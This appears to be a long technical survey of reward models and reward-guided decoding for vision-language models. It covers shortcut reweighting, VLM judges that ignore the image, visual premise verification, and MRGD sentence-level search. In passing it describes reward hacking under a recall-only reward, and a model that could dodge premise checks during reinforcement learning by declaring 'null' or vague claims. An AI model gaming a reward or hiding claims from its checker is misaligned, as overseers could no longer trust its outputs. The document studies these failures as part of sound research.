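A text-only model's success shows that a shortcut exists, but the ordinary reward model may not rely on it. To measure how much it does, the team defined *shortcut-failure degradation*. They train a text-only model on the same data as the ordinary one, then split an unfamiliar test set into the pairs the text-only model gets right and the pairs it gets wrong. The degradation is the ordinary model's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second.

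Suppose the text-only model is right on 240 of 400 pairs. The ordinary model, which has the images, gets 204 of those 240 right (85%) but only 72 of the other 160 (45%). Its overall accuracy is 69%, which looks mediocre but usable. However, its degradation is 40 points, and it does worse than chance on the pairs where the wording misleads.

Those numbers are invented but typical. Across the six combinations of training set and unfamiliar test set, the measured degradation ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5.

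The measure probably overstates the reliance somewhat. Both models will tend to misjudge pairs that are mislabeled or hard for any reason, which produces a gap even if the ordinary model uses the image properly. But such pairs are unlikely to account for most of a 40-point gap, and the remedy below reduced the gap in all six combinations.

### Training with a text-only twin

The remedy uses the text-only model during training to find the pairs that require the image:

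1. The software makes two copies of the same VLM with a scoring head. The main model receives the image, the prompt and the answers. The twin receives only the prompt and the answers.
2. For each training pair, it computes the Bradley-Terry loss of the main model, $\mathcal{L}$, and of the twin, $\mathcal{L}_t$.
3. It multiplies the main model's loss by the twin's share of the two losses, which the paper calls the shortcut-failure coefficient:

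$$\text{SFC} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L}+\mathcal{L}_t}$$

4. It updates the models, treating the coefficient as a fixed number so that the main model can't lower its loss by manipulating the weight.
5. After training, the developer discards the twin. The finished reward model costs no more to run than an ordinary one.

If two captions differ only in whether there is a knife or a fork on the table, the twin cannot distinguish the right one from the wrong one. It gives them equal scores, for a loss of 0.69. The main model has learned to use the image and has a loss of 0.20, so the pair's weight is $0.69/(0.20+0.69) = 0.78$. In another pair, the rejected caption contains a telltale phrase, so the twin's loss is only 0.05. If the main model's loss is again 0.20, the weight is $0.05/(0.20+0.05) = 0.20$, about a quarter of the first pair's weight.

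The effect is even stronger if the main model has not yet learned the telltale phrase. If the main model's loss is 0.69 and the twin's is 0.05, the weight is 0.07. Ordinary training would push the main model to learn the phrase, but this low weight removes almost all of that pressure.

The paper also gives an idealised formula for the weight. If the image removes a share $\rho$ of the uncertainty that the text leaves about which answer is preferred, the weight is about $1/(2-\rho)$. It rises from 0.5 when the image removes none of that uncertainty to 1 when the image removes all of it.

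The twin can't distinguish a shortcut from a good reason that is visible in the text. If people prefer an answer because it is clearer, the twin will learn that preference too, and the method will give the pair less weight. This may be why accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Accuracy on unfamiliar data rose from 68.1% to 78.5%. Smaller versions of the base model, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on unfamiliar data.

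A 10-point gain is large for a change that needs no new data. But ordinary training on VLFeedback already gave 79.3% on the other two datasets, so choosing a better dataset can matter as much as reweighting a poor one.

### Picking the best of 64 answers

The team also tested the reward models in best-of-N sampling on three free-form benchmarks. InternVL2-8B generated 64 answers to each question, each reward model picked one, and GPT-4o scored it. MM-Vet covers a range of visual skills, LLaVA-Bench measures helpfulness, and MMHal-V measures how well answers avoid hallucinations. Higher scores are better on all three.

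| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no selection) | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

Using a standard reward model to select from 64 answers sometimes gave a worse answer than not selecting at all. With the RLHF-V model, the MM-Vet score fell from 43.4 to 39.9, and with the POVID model, the LLaVA-Bench score fell from 73.3 to 69.6. This would be expected if the reward model scored answers by their wording, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer with the favoured wording and the wrong content.

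The reweighted models beat their standard counterparts in all nine comparisons, and selecting with them never did worse than no selection. Some margins were small, such as 0.6 points on MM-Vet for POVID. The most useful model was again the one trained on VLFeedback.

A similar problem can occur when a verifier supplies the reward. In *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), a VLM trained with captions that gave away the answers earned nearly full reward, but its score from images alone rose by only 0.12, compared with 0.32 for a VLM trained without the captions.

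### Judges that see the error and ignore it

GPT-4o, which marked the answers in these tests, has a related weakness. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) asked existing VLMs to pick the better of two answers to a question about an image. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. On VL-RewardBench, the figures were 61.1% and 57.9%. None of the six judges in the comparison lost much more than 4 points without the image on either benchmark.

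These judges weren't trained on POVID or RLHF-V, so a flaw in one dataset can't be the explanation. Zou and colleagues found that the judges favour the more informative answer. In one example, a judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park. One correctly said that the image doesn't show the name, while the other invented a name and claimed it was inscribed on a bench. The judge picked the invented name, although the same model answered correctly when asked the question directly.

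When people preferred the more informative answer, GPT-4o agreed with them 85.3% of the time. When they preferred the less informative one, it agreed only 26.3% of the time. That is a gap of 59 points, and it was still 44.6 points after the team restricted the comparison to answers of similar length. As with POVID, controlling for length removed only part of the problem. (GPT-4o also decided which answers were more informative, so the labels and the verdicts may share some of its tastes.)

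GPT-4o's agreement with people rose from 66.5% to 75.8% when, as the judge, it first corrected both answers against the image, merged the corrections into a reference, and compared the answers with that reference. But agreement only reached 45.3% when the less informative answer was the better one. In a timing test with another model, the extra steps roughly doubled the time per judgement.

A judge can miss a visual error because it misperceives the image or because it doesn't use what it perceives. To separate the two, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed a visual fact in a correct answer. They had the judge compare the original and edited answers, and also asked it about that fact directly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to prefer the correct answer in 30.5% of pairs. This included 14.0% of all pairs where it also got the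 direct question wrong and 16.4% where it got the question right. Judges did much better when the edited answer also contained faulty reasoning, which they could spot from the text.

Training another judge, Flex-Judge, on such edited answers cut its error rate from 23.5% to 14.3%. But the test pairs were made with the same kind of editing as the training pairs, and given the POVID results, some of the gain may not come from better use of the image.

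Newer judges vary widely in how much they use the image. For *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had VLMs score answers from 1 to 10, then replaced the image with a black one and measured how much of the possible drop in score occurred. A fall from 9 to 3 would count as 75%, because it is 6 points out of a possible 8. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 91%, Claude Opus 4.5 68% and GPT-5.1 only 19%. LLaVA-Critic-72B, which was trained specifically to judge, averaged 15%. When an unrelated picture replaced the right one, Gemini and Claude both reached 96%, but GPT-5.1 reached 30% and LLaVA-Critic-72B 25%. Evidently, neither a VLM's general ability nor training as a judge guarantees that it will use the image when scoring.

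### Checking the facts behind each step

The methods so far still mix perception with everything else in a single score. *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, March 2026) separates them with a system called explicit visual premise verification. The system works with a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution instead of the whole, and lowers a step's score when the visual facts behind it are doubtful. The tasks are mostly mathematics problems with diagrams. In the paper's opening example, an earlier process reward model rewards a fluent step about a "cylindrical hole" that isn't in the diagram.

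The prompt tells the base model to write a checklist entry next to each step, giving the visual fact that the step relies on, such as "the radius is 3", or "null" if there is none. Separately, a second model extracts a list of facts from the image, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. The list contains numbers, relations such as "parallel", and structures such as a cone on top of a cylinder. The software compares each checklist entry $j$ with this list and gives it a support score $p_j$. A number that agrees with an extracted fact to within 15% gets that fact's confidence as its score. A clear claim with no match gets 0, and one too vague to classify gets 0.5.

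The reliability $r$ of the solution is the geometric mean of its $M$ support scores, with a tiny constant $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ to avoid taking the logarithm of zero:

$$r = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log(\epsilon+p_j)\Big), \qquad R_t = \sigma\big(10\,(r-0.5)\big)\,R_t^{\text{base}}$$

Here $R_t^{\text{base}}$ is the process reward model's score for step $t$, between −1 and 1. The discount applies only to steps with a visual fact on the checklist.

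Suppose a solution makes three visual claims with support scores of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.88. Then $r = 0.92$, the multiplier is 0.985, and a step score of 0.80 becomes 0.79. If the third claim is instead the imaginary hole, with a support score of 0, $r$ falls to about 0.01, the multiplier falls to 0.007, and the same step score becomes 0.006. One unsupported claim reduces the score of every visual step in the solution to almost zero, including steps based on facts that the system has confirmed. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation.

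The discount also moves negative scores towards zero, an effect the paper doesn't discuss. If the process reward model correctly scored a bad visual step at −0.80, the discount raises that score to near 0. A solution with an invented premise can therefore score higher after the discount if the reward model had already penalized that premise.

On VisualProcessBench, which tests whether models can identify wrong steps, the team's own process reward model scored 67.5 out of 100, compared with 62.0 for the earlier VisualPRM. The measure averages performance on right and wrong steps. Adding the system to other judges raised Qwen3-VL-235B from 58.5 to 65.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 67.1 to 68.6. The discount, as the paper defines it, can't have caused these gains, because the test counts a step as correct if its score is above zero, and multiplying by a positive number never changes the sign. The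 other judges also received the extracted facts as input, which is probably why they improved. When the team falsified a growing share of the facts, accuracy fell steadily.

In best-of-8, selection improved the answers of three versions of the VLM InternVL2.5. The figures are simple averages of the accuracy on six benchmarks:

| Base model | No selection | VisualPRM | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
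| 8 billion parameters | 36.7% | 45.1% | 46.4% |
| 26 billion | 41.1% | 49.6% | 50.5% |
| 38 billion | 48.5% | 54.1% | 58.3% |

The discount can influence this selection, but it seems to contribute little. Ranking solutions by the share of steps with a positive score, which the discount can't affect, lowered the results by only 0.7 to 1.0 points. Most of the benefit must come from the process reward model and the extracted facts.

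The system also depends on the base model to report its own visual claims. In a human check of 415 solutions, the base models failed to declare a visual claim in 77 of the 1,305 steps that needed the image, or 5.9%. The rate was 10.6% for the smallest model and 1.2% for the largest. Wang and colleagues argue that there is little incentive to misreport, because a separate model scores the steps. That is reasonable as long as the system only selects among finished answers. If a developer used the score in reinforcement learning, a model could avoid the discount on an invented premise by writing "null", or reduce it by making the claim too vague to classify.

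In a check of 534 problems, 82% of the extracted facts were correct, and the extracted list contained 92% of the facts needed for the solution. Such a list is possible because each problem needs only a few facts. In a free description, any correct detail missing from the list would count as unsupported and lower the reliability of the whole caption.

*Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a model called Perceval, which finds the visual claims in the answer itself and compares each one with the image. This avoids both lists, so the base model can't keep a claim from being checked by leaving it off a checklist. Perceval returns the claims it classifies as wrong. The software can then cut the answer off at the error and have the base model continue from there, or penalise only the wrong words during training.

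## How does a reward model guide an answer sentence by sentence?

Perceval lets the base model rewrite an answer from the point of an error. Multimodal reward-guided decoding (MRGD), which Mañas and colleagues built in August 2025, instead compares several versions of each sentence before keeping one. It gives each version one score for avoiding invented objects and another for mentioning the objects in the image. Users can change the balance between the two scores with every request.

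Checking sentence by sentence makes sense because errors become more common later in a caption. Deng, Chen and Hooi (2024), in *Seeing is Believing*, examined captions by three VLMs and found wrong objects more often in later sentences. The pattern remained when they counted only the first error in each caption, so early mistakes leading to later ones can't fully explain it. They suggest that the models may pay less attention to the image as the text grows.

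### One step of the search

MRGD builds a caption in a loop:

1. The base model samples $k$ versions of the next sentence (30 in the main experiments).
2. Two reward models score the caption so far with each version added.
3. The software combines the two scores and keeps the version with the highest total.
4. The loop repeats from the longer caption until the chosen text contains the end marker.

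The combined score is

$$s = w\,r_{\text{hal}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{rec}}$$

where $r_{\text{hal}}$ is the hallucination reward, which is higher for captions with fewer invented objects, and $r_{\text{rec}}$ is an estimate of object recall. The user chooses the weight $w$ between 0 and 1.

The kitchen photograph from earlier shows a knife and an oven but no fork or sink. The caption so far is "A person stands at a table." The table below gives three candidates for the next sentence, with invented scores and the winner for each setting in bold.

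| Candidate | $r_{\text{hal}}$ | $r_{\text{rec}}$ | $w=1$ | $w=0.5$ | $w=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In front of them is a cup." | 0.9 | 0.3 | **0.90** | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| "The table holds a cup, a bowl and a knife." | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.70 | **0.65** | 0.60 |
| "The table holds a cup, a bowl, a knife and a fork, near an oven and a sink." | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.55 | **0.80** |

The cautious sentence wins when $w$ is above 0.6, and the one with the invented fork and sink wins when $w$ is below 1/3. The base model then continues from the winning sentence and never returns to the other two, even if one of them would have led to a better caption.

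The software waits for a full stop before scoring because a reward model's score also depends on how well formed the text is. A caption that breaks off mid-word could score badly even if everything in it is correct. A second setting, $T$, controls how many sentences the base model writes between checks. With $T=1$ the software checks every sentence, and with a very large $T$ the method becomes ordinary best-of-N.

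In an earlier version of the system, Mañas and colleagues scored text by weighing a single reward against the probability the base model gave it. The 2025 version drops that probability from the score, so the text's fluency depends on the candidates being ordinary samples from the base model.

### A hallucination score with a fixed scale

The hallucination reward comes from PaliGemma, an open 3-billion-parameter VLM from Google, with a linear scoring head at the answer's last token. The team first considered CLIP but rejected it because its text encoder can't process the longer answers.

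The training data combine four sources described above: LLaVA-RLHF (9,400 pairs), an enlarged RLHF-V (5,700), POVID (17,000) and *SugarCrepe* (7,500). *SugarCrepe* is a benchmark whose correct and altered captions serve as chosen and rejected answers to the prompt "Describe this image". Each training step uses about the same number of pairs from every source, so each RLHF-V pair appears roughly three times as often as each POVID pair. Training took about nine minutes on eight H100 GPUs.

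The loss adds two squared errors to the Bradley-Terry term. With $r^{+}$ for the chosen answer's score and $r^{-}$ for the rejected one's, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(r^{+}-r^{-}) + (r^{+}-1)^2 + (r^{-})^2$$

The additions pull the scores of chosen answers towards 1 and those of rejected answers towards 0. This matters because MRGD adds this score to another one. As with best-of-N, adding the same constant to every candidate's score for a prompt doesn't change which candidate scores highest, even if the constant differs between prompts.

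Rescaling the hallucination scores, by contrast, can change the ranking. If every hallucination score is doubled, the totals at $w=0.5$ become 1.05, 1.00 and 0.70, and the first sentence wins. This has the same effect on the ranking as raising $w$ from 0.5 to 0.67.

The Bradley-Terry loss on its own doesn't always settle the scale. If a model can reliably separate the chosen answers from the rejected ones, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the size of the scores depends partly on how long training lasts. The squared errors stop this growth. For a pair that the model can separate completely, the optimum lies at $r^{+}=1+a$ and $r^{-}=-a$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

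$$2a = \sigma\big(-(1+2a)\big), \qquad a \approx 0.11$$

The best scores are about 1.11 and −0.11, slightly outside the two targets because the Bradley-Terry term still pushes the scores apart. Two answers that the model can't distinguish both get 0.5.

Once the scale is fixed, the difference between two scores no longer translates directly into a preference probability. The gap of 1.23 corresponds to a probability of only 77%, even if nobody would ever choose the worse answer. This hardly matters for choosing among candidates. Mañas and colleagues could also have used a logistic function to force the output into the range from 0 to 1, but such functions flatten out near their limits, which makes the gradients very small during training.

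On held-out pairs from the four sources, the reward model scored the chosen answer higher 82.05% of the time. On 5,000 examples from VLFeedback, which it had not trained on, it scored the best-rated answer above the worst-rated one 67.68% of the time. Part of the drop is explained by GPT-4V's ratings in VLFeedback, which also depend on helpfulness. The 82.05% figure may overstate the model's accuracy, because some of the POVID pairs in the test can be decided by their wording alone.

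### Estimating recall without training

Mañas and colleagues assembled the recall reward from existing tools. An object detector, OWLv2, lists $n$ objects in the image, and a word tagger picks out the $m$ objects named in the caption. Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns text into vectors, then measures how similar each word is to each detected object. A word counts as a hit if its highest similarity exceeds a threshold $\tau$ of 0.5:

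$$r_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{I}\Big(\max_{j}\,\text{sim}_{ij} > \tau\Big)$$

The detector and tagger are both unreliable. On MSCOCO, the detector had a precision of 63.16% and a recall of 55.83%, and the tagger had a precision of 67.04% and a recall of 54.54%. More than a third of the detections were wrong, so a caption can earn credit for naming an object that the detector falsely detected.

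The printed formula also doesn't measure recall exactly, because the sum counts words in the caption, not objects in the image. Suppose the detector finds a person, a table, a cup and a bowl. A caption that mentions a man, a cook and a person may get three hits for the same detection and score 3/4, although it covers only one of the four objects. With enough near-synonyms, the score could even exceed 1. To measure recall, the sum should run over the detected objects and ask whether any word in the caption matches each one:

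$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}\Big(\max_{i}\,\text{sim}_{ij} > \tau\Big)$$

This version would give the caption 1/4.

A test with other thresholds is consistent with this concern. At $w=0.5$, raising $\tau$ from 0.5 to 0.9, which accepts only very close matches, reduced the share of wrong objects on MSCOCO from 5.34% to 5.00% and lowered recall by only 0.3 points. On AMBER, a second benchmark with 1,000 annotated images, the stricter threshold reduced hallucinations and slightly raised recall. The differences are small, but they don't suggest that loose matching helps.

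The recall reward also has a scale problem, because each additional hit adds less to the score when the detector finds more objects. It found 21.4 objects per image in a sample from MSCOCO and 9.9 in one from AMBER, so an additional hit adds about 0.05 to the score of a typical MSCOCO caption and 0.10 to that of an AMBER caption. At the same $w$, recall has less influence in a crowded picture, where a caption can leave out the most. Mañas and colleagues give this as the reason the best setting differed between the benchmarks. A user who moves the slider to 0.5 will get a different balance from one photograph to the next, even though the hallucination reward has a fixed scale.

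### What the two scores achieved

The main experiment used LLaVA-1.5 with 30 candidates per sentence. All figures are percentages. "Captions with an error" stands for CHAIR-s and the equivalent AMBER measure.

| Setting | MSCOCO: CHAIR-i | Captions with an error | Recall | AMBER: CHAIR-i | Captions with an error | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 15.05 | 48.94 | 81.30 | 7.6 | 31.8 | 49.3 |
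| $w=1$ | 4.53 | 18.19 | 76.04 | 3.4 | 15.9 | 52.4 |
| $w=0.75$ | 4.76 | 19.28 | 76.84 | 3.2 | 17.3 | 56.7 |
| $w=0.5$ | 5.34 | 22.54 | 78.63 | 4.4 | 25.4 | 60.8 |
| $w=0.25$ | 7.67 | 32.63 | 81.56 | 6.5 | 37.7 | 63.8 |
| $w=0$ | 24.20 | 73.42 | 85.23 | 14.8 | 65.0 | 64.3 |

With $w=1$, the share of wrong objects on MSCOCO fell by 70% while recall fell by about 5 points. The captions were 6% longer on average, so the drop in errors didn't come from shorter captions. On AMBER, recall improved even though the recall reward had no weight. With $w=0.25$, LLaVA-1.5 made half as many object errors on MSCOCO as under greedy decoding and mentioned slightly more of the objects present.

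The last row shows reward hacking. The recall reward doesn't penalise invented objects, and when it was the only reward used to choose sentences, almost a quarter of the objects mentioned were wrong. Compared with $w=0.25$, recall on MSCOCO rose by less than 4 points while the error rate tripled. A modest weight on the hallucination reward prevented most of these errors.

The photograph of the otter with two frisbees, in which LLaVA-1.5 described the otter as a brown bear under greedy decoding, is a less clear example of the trade-off. At $w=1$ the caption correctly mentions a black otter and two round objects. At $w=0$ it mentions the otter and the frisbees but adds a small boat in the background. At the middle setting it describes the animal as "possibly a beaver", so a balanced weight doesn't guarantee a caption that combines the strengths of both extremes.

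More search without a reward model didn't help. Beam search keeps several partial texts and looks for the one with the highest probability under the base model. With 30 beams, CHAIR-i was still 15.68. Telling the model to be accurate and avoid assumptions lowered it only to 13.50. The same instruction made Llama-3.2-Vision write much longer captions, and the share of captions with an error rose from 20.5% to 25.2%.

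Mañas and colleagues also compare MRGD with versions of LLaVA-1.5 that other teams had fine-tuned to reduce hallucinations. The closest of these, fine-tuned on POVID, had a CHAIR-i of 5.4, but 31.8% of its captions contained an error. MRGD at $w=1$ does better on both measures. The comparison is rough, though, because Mañas and colleagues took most of the other models' figures from other papers, often with different or unclear decoding settings, and the POVID figures don't include recall.

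The gains were smaller for two newer base models. The next table gives the MSCOCO results.

| Base model | Setting | CHAIR-i | Captions with an error | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision, 11 billion parameters | greedy | 5.82 | 20.52 | 71.45 |
| | $w=1$ | 4.38 | 15.50 | 69.54 |
| | $w=0.5$ | 4.76 | 16.75 | 71.47 |
| | $w=0$ | 6.89 | 24.50 | 74.13 |
| SmolVLM-2, 2.2 billion parameters | greedy | 6.06 | 20.08 | 70.17 |
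| | $w=1$ | 4.32 | 14.38 | 68.04 |
| | $w=0.5$ | 4.98 | 16.46 | 69.93 |
| | $w=0$ | 7.09 | 25.00 | 73.22 |

The obvious explanation is that these models make fewer object errors to begin with. The sampling temperature probably matters too, because the team set it much lower for the newer models, which makes the candidates more alike and leaves less to choose from. Similar candidates would also explain why errors rose so little at $w=0$. Still, with $w=0.5$ both models made fewer errors at practically the same recall, without any retraining of the reward models. For Llama-3.2-Vision, this improvement came on top of its developers' own preference training.

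All three base models ended up at almost the same CHAIR-i with $w=1$ (4.53, 4.38 and 4.32), although LLaVA-1.5 started out much worse. The remaining errors may mostly be ones the reward model can't recognise. Some may also be false alarms by CHAIR, which would limit how low any method could score.

### Why five sentences can beat thirty captions

MRGD with 5 candidates per sentence produced captions with fewer wrong objects than best-of-N with 30 complete captions. Both used the same reward model on LLaVA-1.5, but MRGD needed only about a sixth as much sampled text.

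The advantage comes from being able to combine good sentences. Suppose a caption has six sentences and each sampled sentence has a 60% chance of being free of errors, independently of the others. A whole caption is then error-free with probability $0.6^6$, or 4.7%. With a perfect scorer, the two methods succeed this often:

- Best-of-30 needs one flawless caption among the 30, which has a probability of $1-(1-0.6^6)^{30}$, or 76%.
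- Sentence-level search with 5 candidates needs one flawless sentence at each of the six steps, which has a probability of $(1-0.4^5)^6$, or 94%.

With twelve sentences, the first figure drops to 6% and the second only to 88%. Best-of-N has to find a caption in which every sentence is correct, and such captions become exponentially rarer as the number of sentences grows.

This idea came from work on text-only models. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) introduced selecting text in short blocks and reached rewards similar to those of best-of-N with far fewer candidates. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) explains that choosing block by block in effect scores an exponentially large number of complete texts. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) compared the two approaches on 1,024 prompts and found that as few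 as 4 candidates per 16-token block gave higher rewards than 16 complete responses of 256 tokens.

The mathematical results cover only simplified cases. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows why selecting whole sequences becomes inefficient as they get longer, but it assumes that the parts of a sequence are independent and that the total reward is the average of the parts' rewards. Neither assumption holds for real captions. For example, a second sentence is much more likely to mention a bear if the first one does. This dependence may favour early checks even more, since rejecting the first mention also prevents later ones.

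Efficient selection is also efficient at exploiting a scorer's mistakes. The usual measure of how far selection moves the output away from the base model's ordinary writing is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For best-of-N, as *Soft Best-of-n Sampling* notes, it is at most

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This limit is 2.4 for 30 complete captions. With 5 candidates it is 0.8 per sentence, so the total over six sentences can reach 4.9. With 30 candidates per sentence, that total can reach 14.6. These are upper limits, and the method is meant to move away from the base model's usual output. But when the shift is larger, a flawed reward can also do more damage, as it did at $w=0$.

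### From CLIP scores to a trained reward model

Guiding a VLM sentence by sentence was not new in 2025. Deng and colleagues had done it in February 2024 without training anything. Their method, CLIP-guided decoding, uses SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. It keeps $N$ partial captions at once and samples $M$ next sentences for each. Of the resulting $N \times M$ captions, it keeps the $N$ with the highest value of

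$$F = (1-\alpha)\,f_{\theta} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\cos(\text{image},\ \text{sentence}_i)$$

Here $f_{\theta}$ is the average log-probability that the base model gives to the caption's tokens, and $t$ is the number of sentences so far. With the default $\alpha$ of 0.99, the match with the image receives almost all the weight. The results for LLaVA-1.5 on 500 MSCOCO images show what a wider search brought and cost:

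| Captions kept ($N$) | Sentences sampled for each ($M$) | CHAIR-i | Captions with an error | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | | 13.11 | 44.67% | 3.79 |
| 1 | 3 | 9.90 | 37.66% | 7.07 |
| 1 | 5 | 8.95 | 34.50% | 10.24 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.12 | 29.73% | 19.13 |
| 3 | 5 | 6.78 | 28.40% | 29.81 |

Without the SigLIP term, the search did about as well as greedy decoding, so the improvement came from the scorer. CLIP also worked as a guide, even though LLaVA-1.5 already uses the same CLIP model as its visual encoder. The base model evidently has information about the image that it does not use when generating text.

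Mañas and colleagues ran this method on all 5,000 images of their test and got a CHAIR-i of 9.48, compared with 4.53 for MRGD at $w=1$. Part of that gap is probably due to search size, because Deng and colleagues' default is nine candidate sentences per step and MRGD used 30. A better comparison uses SigLIP as the scorer in MRGD's own 30-candidate search, which gave a CHAIR-i of 7.19 and recall of 73.7%, compared with 4.53 and 76.0% with the trained reward model. That difference isn't due to preference training alone, because SigLIP can read only 64 tokens and so scored just the latest sentence. But MRGD with only 10 candidates reached a CHAIR-i of 5.76, which suggests that the better scorer mattered more than the additional candidates.

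CLIP-style scores can also be poor guides for spatial questions. On a benchmark of varied visual questions, CLIP-guided decoding did better than greedy decoding on most skills but worse on spatial ones. Deng and colleagues attribute the spatial result to CLIP's difficulty capturing relations between objects.

In *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report that their later method, PSRD, beats MRGD, but the MRGD figures they use are for a different model. They found that errors are most frequent at the start of each phrase, so PSRD intervenes phrase by phrase. It uses a small CLIP-based reward model trained on the VLM's own judgements, so it doesn't need human preferences. On AMBER, they give a CHAIR-i of 3.9 for PSRD and 4.4 for MRGD, both listed as LLaVA-1.5 results. But the figures in the MRGD row are those that Mañas and colleagues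 give for SmolVLM-2 at $w=0.5$. For LLaVA-1.5 at $w=1$, MRGD has a CHAIR-i of 3.4. It also has fewer captions with an error than PSRD (15.9% against 20.1%) and higher recall (52.4% against 48.2%).

### Ten times the wait

Mañas and colleagues measured these average times per caption on one A100 GPU:

| Method | CHAIR-i | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 15.05 | 1.35 |
| MRGD, 10 candidates | 5.76 | 6.79 |
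| MRGD, 30 candidates | 4.53 | 14.78 |

Generating thirty candidates takes 11 times as long as greedy decoding, not 30 times, because the GPU can generate them in parallel. This still uses computing capacity that could serve other users. Ten candidates achieve almost nine tenths of the reduction in less than half the time, so ten looks like the better choice for most purposes.

The delay could be a problem for one use the paper proposes, in which a visually impaired person with a smartphone needs very accurate descriptions without a long wait. Changing $w$ takes no extra computation, but every setting needs several candidates to choose from, and a phone can do far less work in parallel than an A100.

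Tamjidi, Dastmalchi and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hallucination Control in Large Vision-Language Models*, avoid sampling whole sentences. At each token, their software looks at the ten most likely candidates and picks out the words for objects. If there is more than one, CLIP compares each with the image, using phrases such as "a photo of a fork". The software rescales the CLIP scores to the range of the base model's raw scores $z$ for these words and mixes the two:

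$$z' = H\,\tilde{\ell} + (1-H)\,z$$

Here $\tilde{\ell}$ is the rescaled CLIP score and $H$ measures the base model's uncertainty between the object words, from 0 to 1. If "fork" has a raw score of 2.2 and "knife" has 2.0, $H$ is about 0.99, and the CLIP scores can reverse their order. If the raw scores are instead 5.0 and 2.0, $H$ is about 0.28, and "fork" stays ahead whatever the CLIP scores are. The method therefore can't correct an error when the base model scores the wrong word far above the right one. It also can't reward a caption for covering more of the picture.

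*Beyond Saying Less* (2026) correctly objects that all methods of this kind delay every answer and leave the model itself no more faithful to the image. A developer who serves millions of requests and wants the same behaviour for every user may well prefer to fine-tune once. MRGD's advantage is that users can choose different balances, and the Llama-3.2-Vision results show that a developer can use it on top of preference training.

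### Which errors and which models the tests cover

CHAIR and AMBER measured only objects in these experiments. Mañas and colleagues leave colours, counts, positions and negation to later work. The hallucination reward may also reduce some errors in these details, since its training pairs include wrong attributes, numbers and relations, but the paper doesn't measure this. The recall reward gives no credit for getting any of these details right.

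Objects also account for a shrinking share of errors in stronger models. In *DetailVerifyBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people correct captions that Gemini 3 Pro wrote for 1,000 images, chosen because they were likely to cause errors. The captions averaged over 200 words. Errors appeared in 26% of captions for natural scenes, 88% for film frames and 90% for posters. The main source of errors was spatial relations in film frames and posters, and misread text in screenshots and charts. The version of PaliGemma in MRGD is poorly equipped to catch such mistakes because it receives images at only 224 by 224 pixels, too few to read small print.

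The base models in the experiments have at most 11 billion parameters, and the largest gains were for LLaVA-1.5, which dates from 2023. Object errors persisted in 2026, when *SAKED* measured an average CHAIR-i of 11.0 across five VLMs under greedy decoding and found errors in 42.8% of captions. But the results for Llama-3.2-Vision and SmolVLM-2 show better than those for LLaVA-1.5 what MRGD would add to a current model, and even they may be too optimistic if the base model interprets the image more accurately than its scorer.

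The evidence on training data is weaker than the paper suggests. Mañas and colleagues trained two more hallucination rewards with different data and tested them with LLaVA-1.5 at $w=0.5$:

| Training data | MSCOCO: CHAIR-i | Captions with an error | AMBER: CHAIR-i | Captions with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four sources | 5.34 | 22.54% | 4.4 | 25.4% |
| With RLAIF-V added | 7.83 | 29.68% | 6.3 | 33.2% |
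| With RLAIF-V added and POVID removed | 8.17 | 34.08% | 5.1 | 29.3% |

They conclude that adding RLAIF-V and removing POVID both made the results worse. The first conclusion is well supported, since every measure worsened when they added the 83,000 RLAIF-V pairs. But they removed POVID only after adding RLAIF-V, so the effect of removing it is the difference between the last two rows of the table. Without POVID, the results got worse on MSCOCO, but on AMBER both error rates improved and recall rose from 57.1% to 59.9%. The table doesn't show whether the original reward model needed POVID, because the team didn't test that model's other three sources without RLAIF-V.

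Changing the detector also had different effects on the two benchmarks. With DETR, an older detector trained on MSCOCO's own object types, recall on MSCOCO rose from 78.6% to 82.0% and CHAIR-i stayed at about 5.4%. This was the best balance of any setting on that benchmark, with higher recall than greedy decoding and about a third of its errors. On AMBER, the same change lowered recall from 60.8% to 53.5%. A detector trained on the test's object types will make guided decoding look better than it would on photographs of other objects.

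## How can an unfinished answer be scored by where it will lead?

MRGD trains its hallucination reward on complete answers, but its sentence-level search uses that reward to score unfinished captions. Even an accurate score for the text so far can result in a bad choice, because a correct sentence may lead the base model to invent something later. A *value model* instead predicts the reward a partial answer will receive once the base model has continued it.

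### Scores that training leaves open

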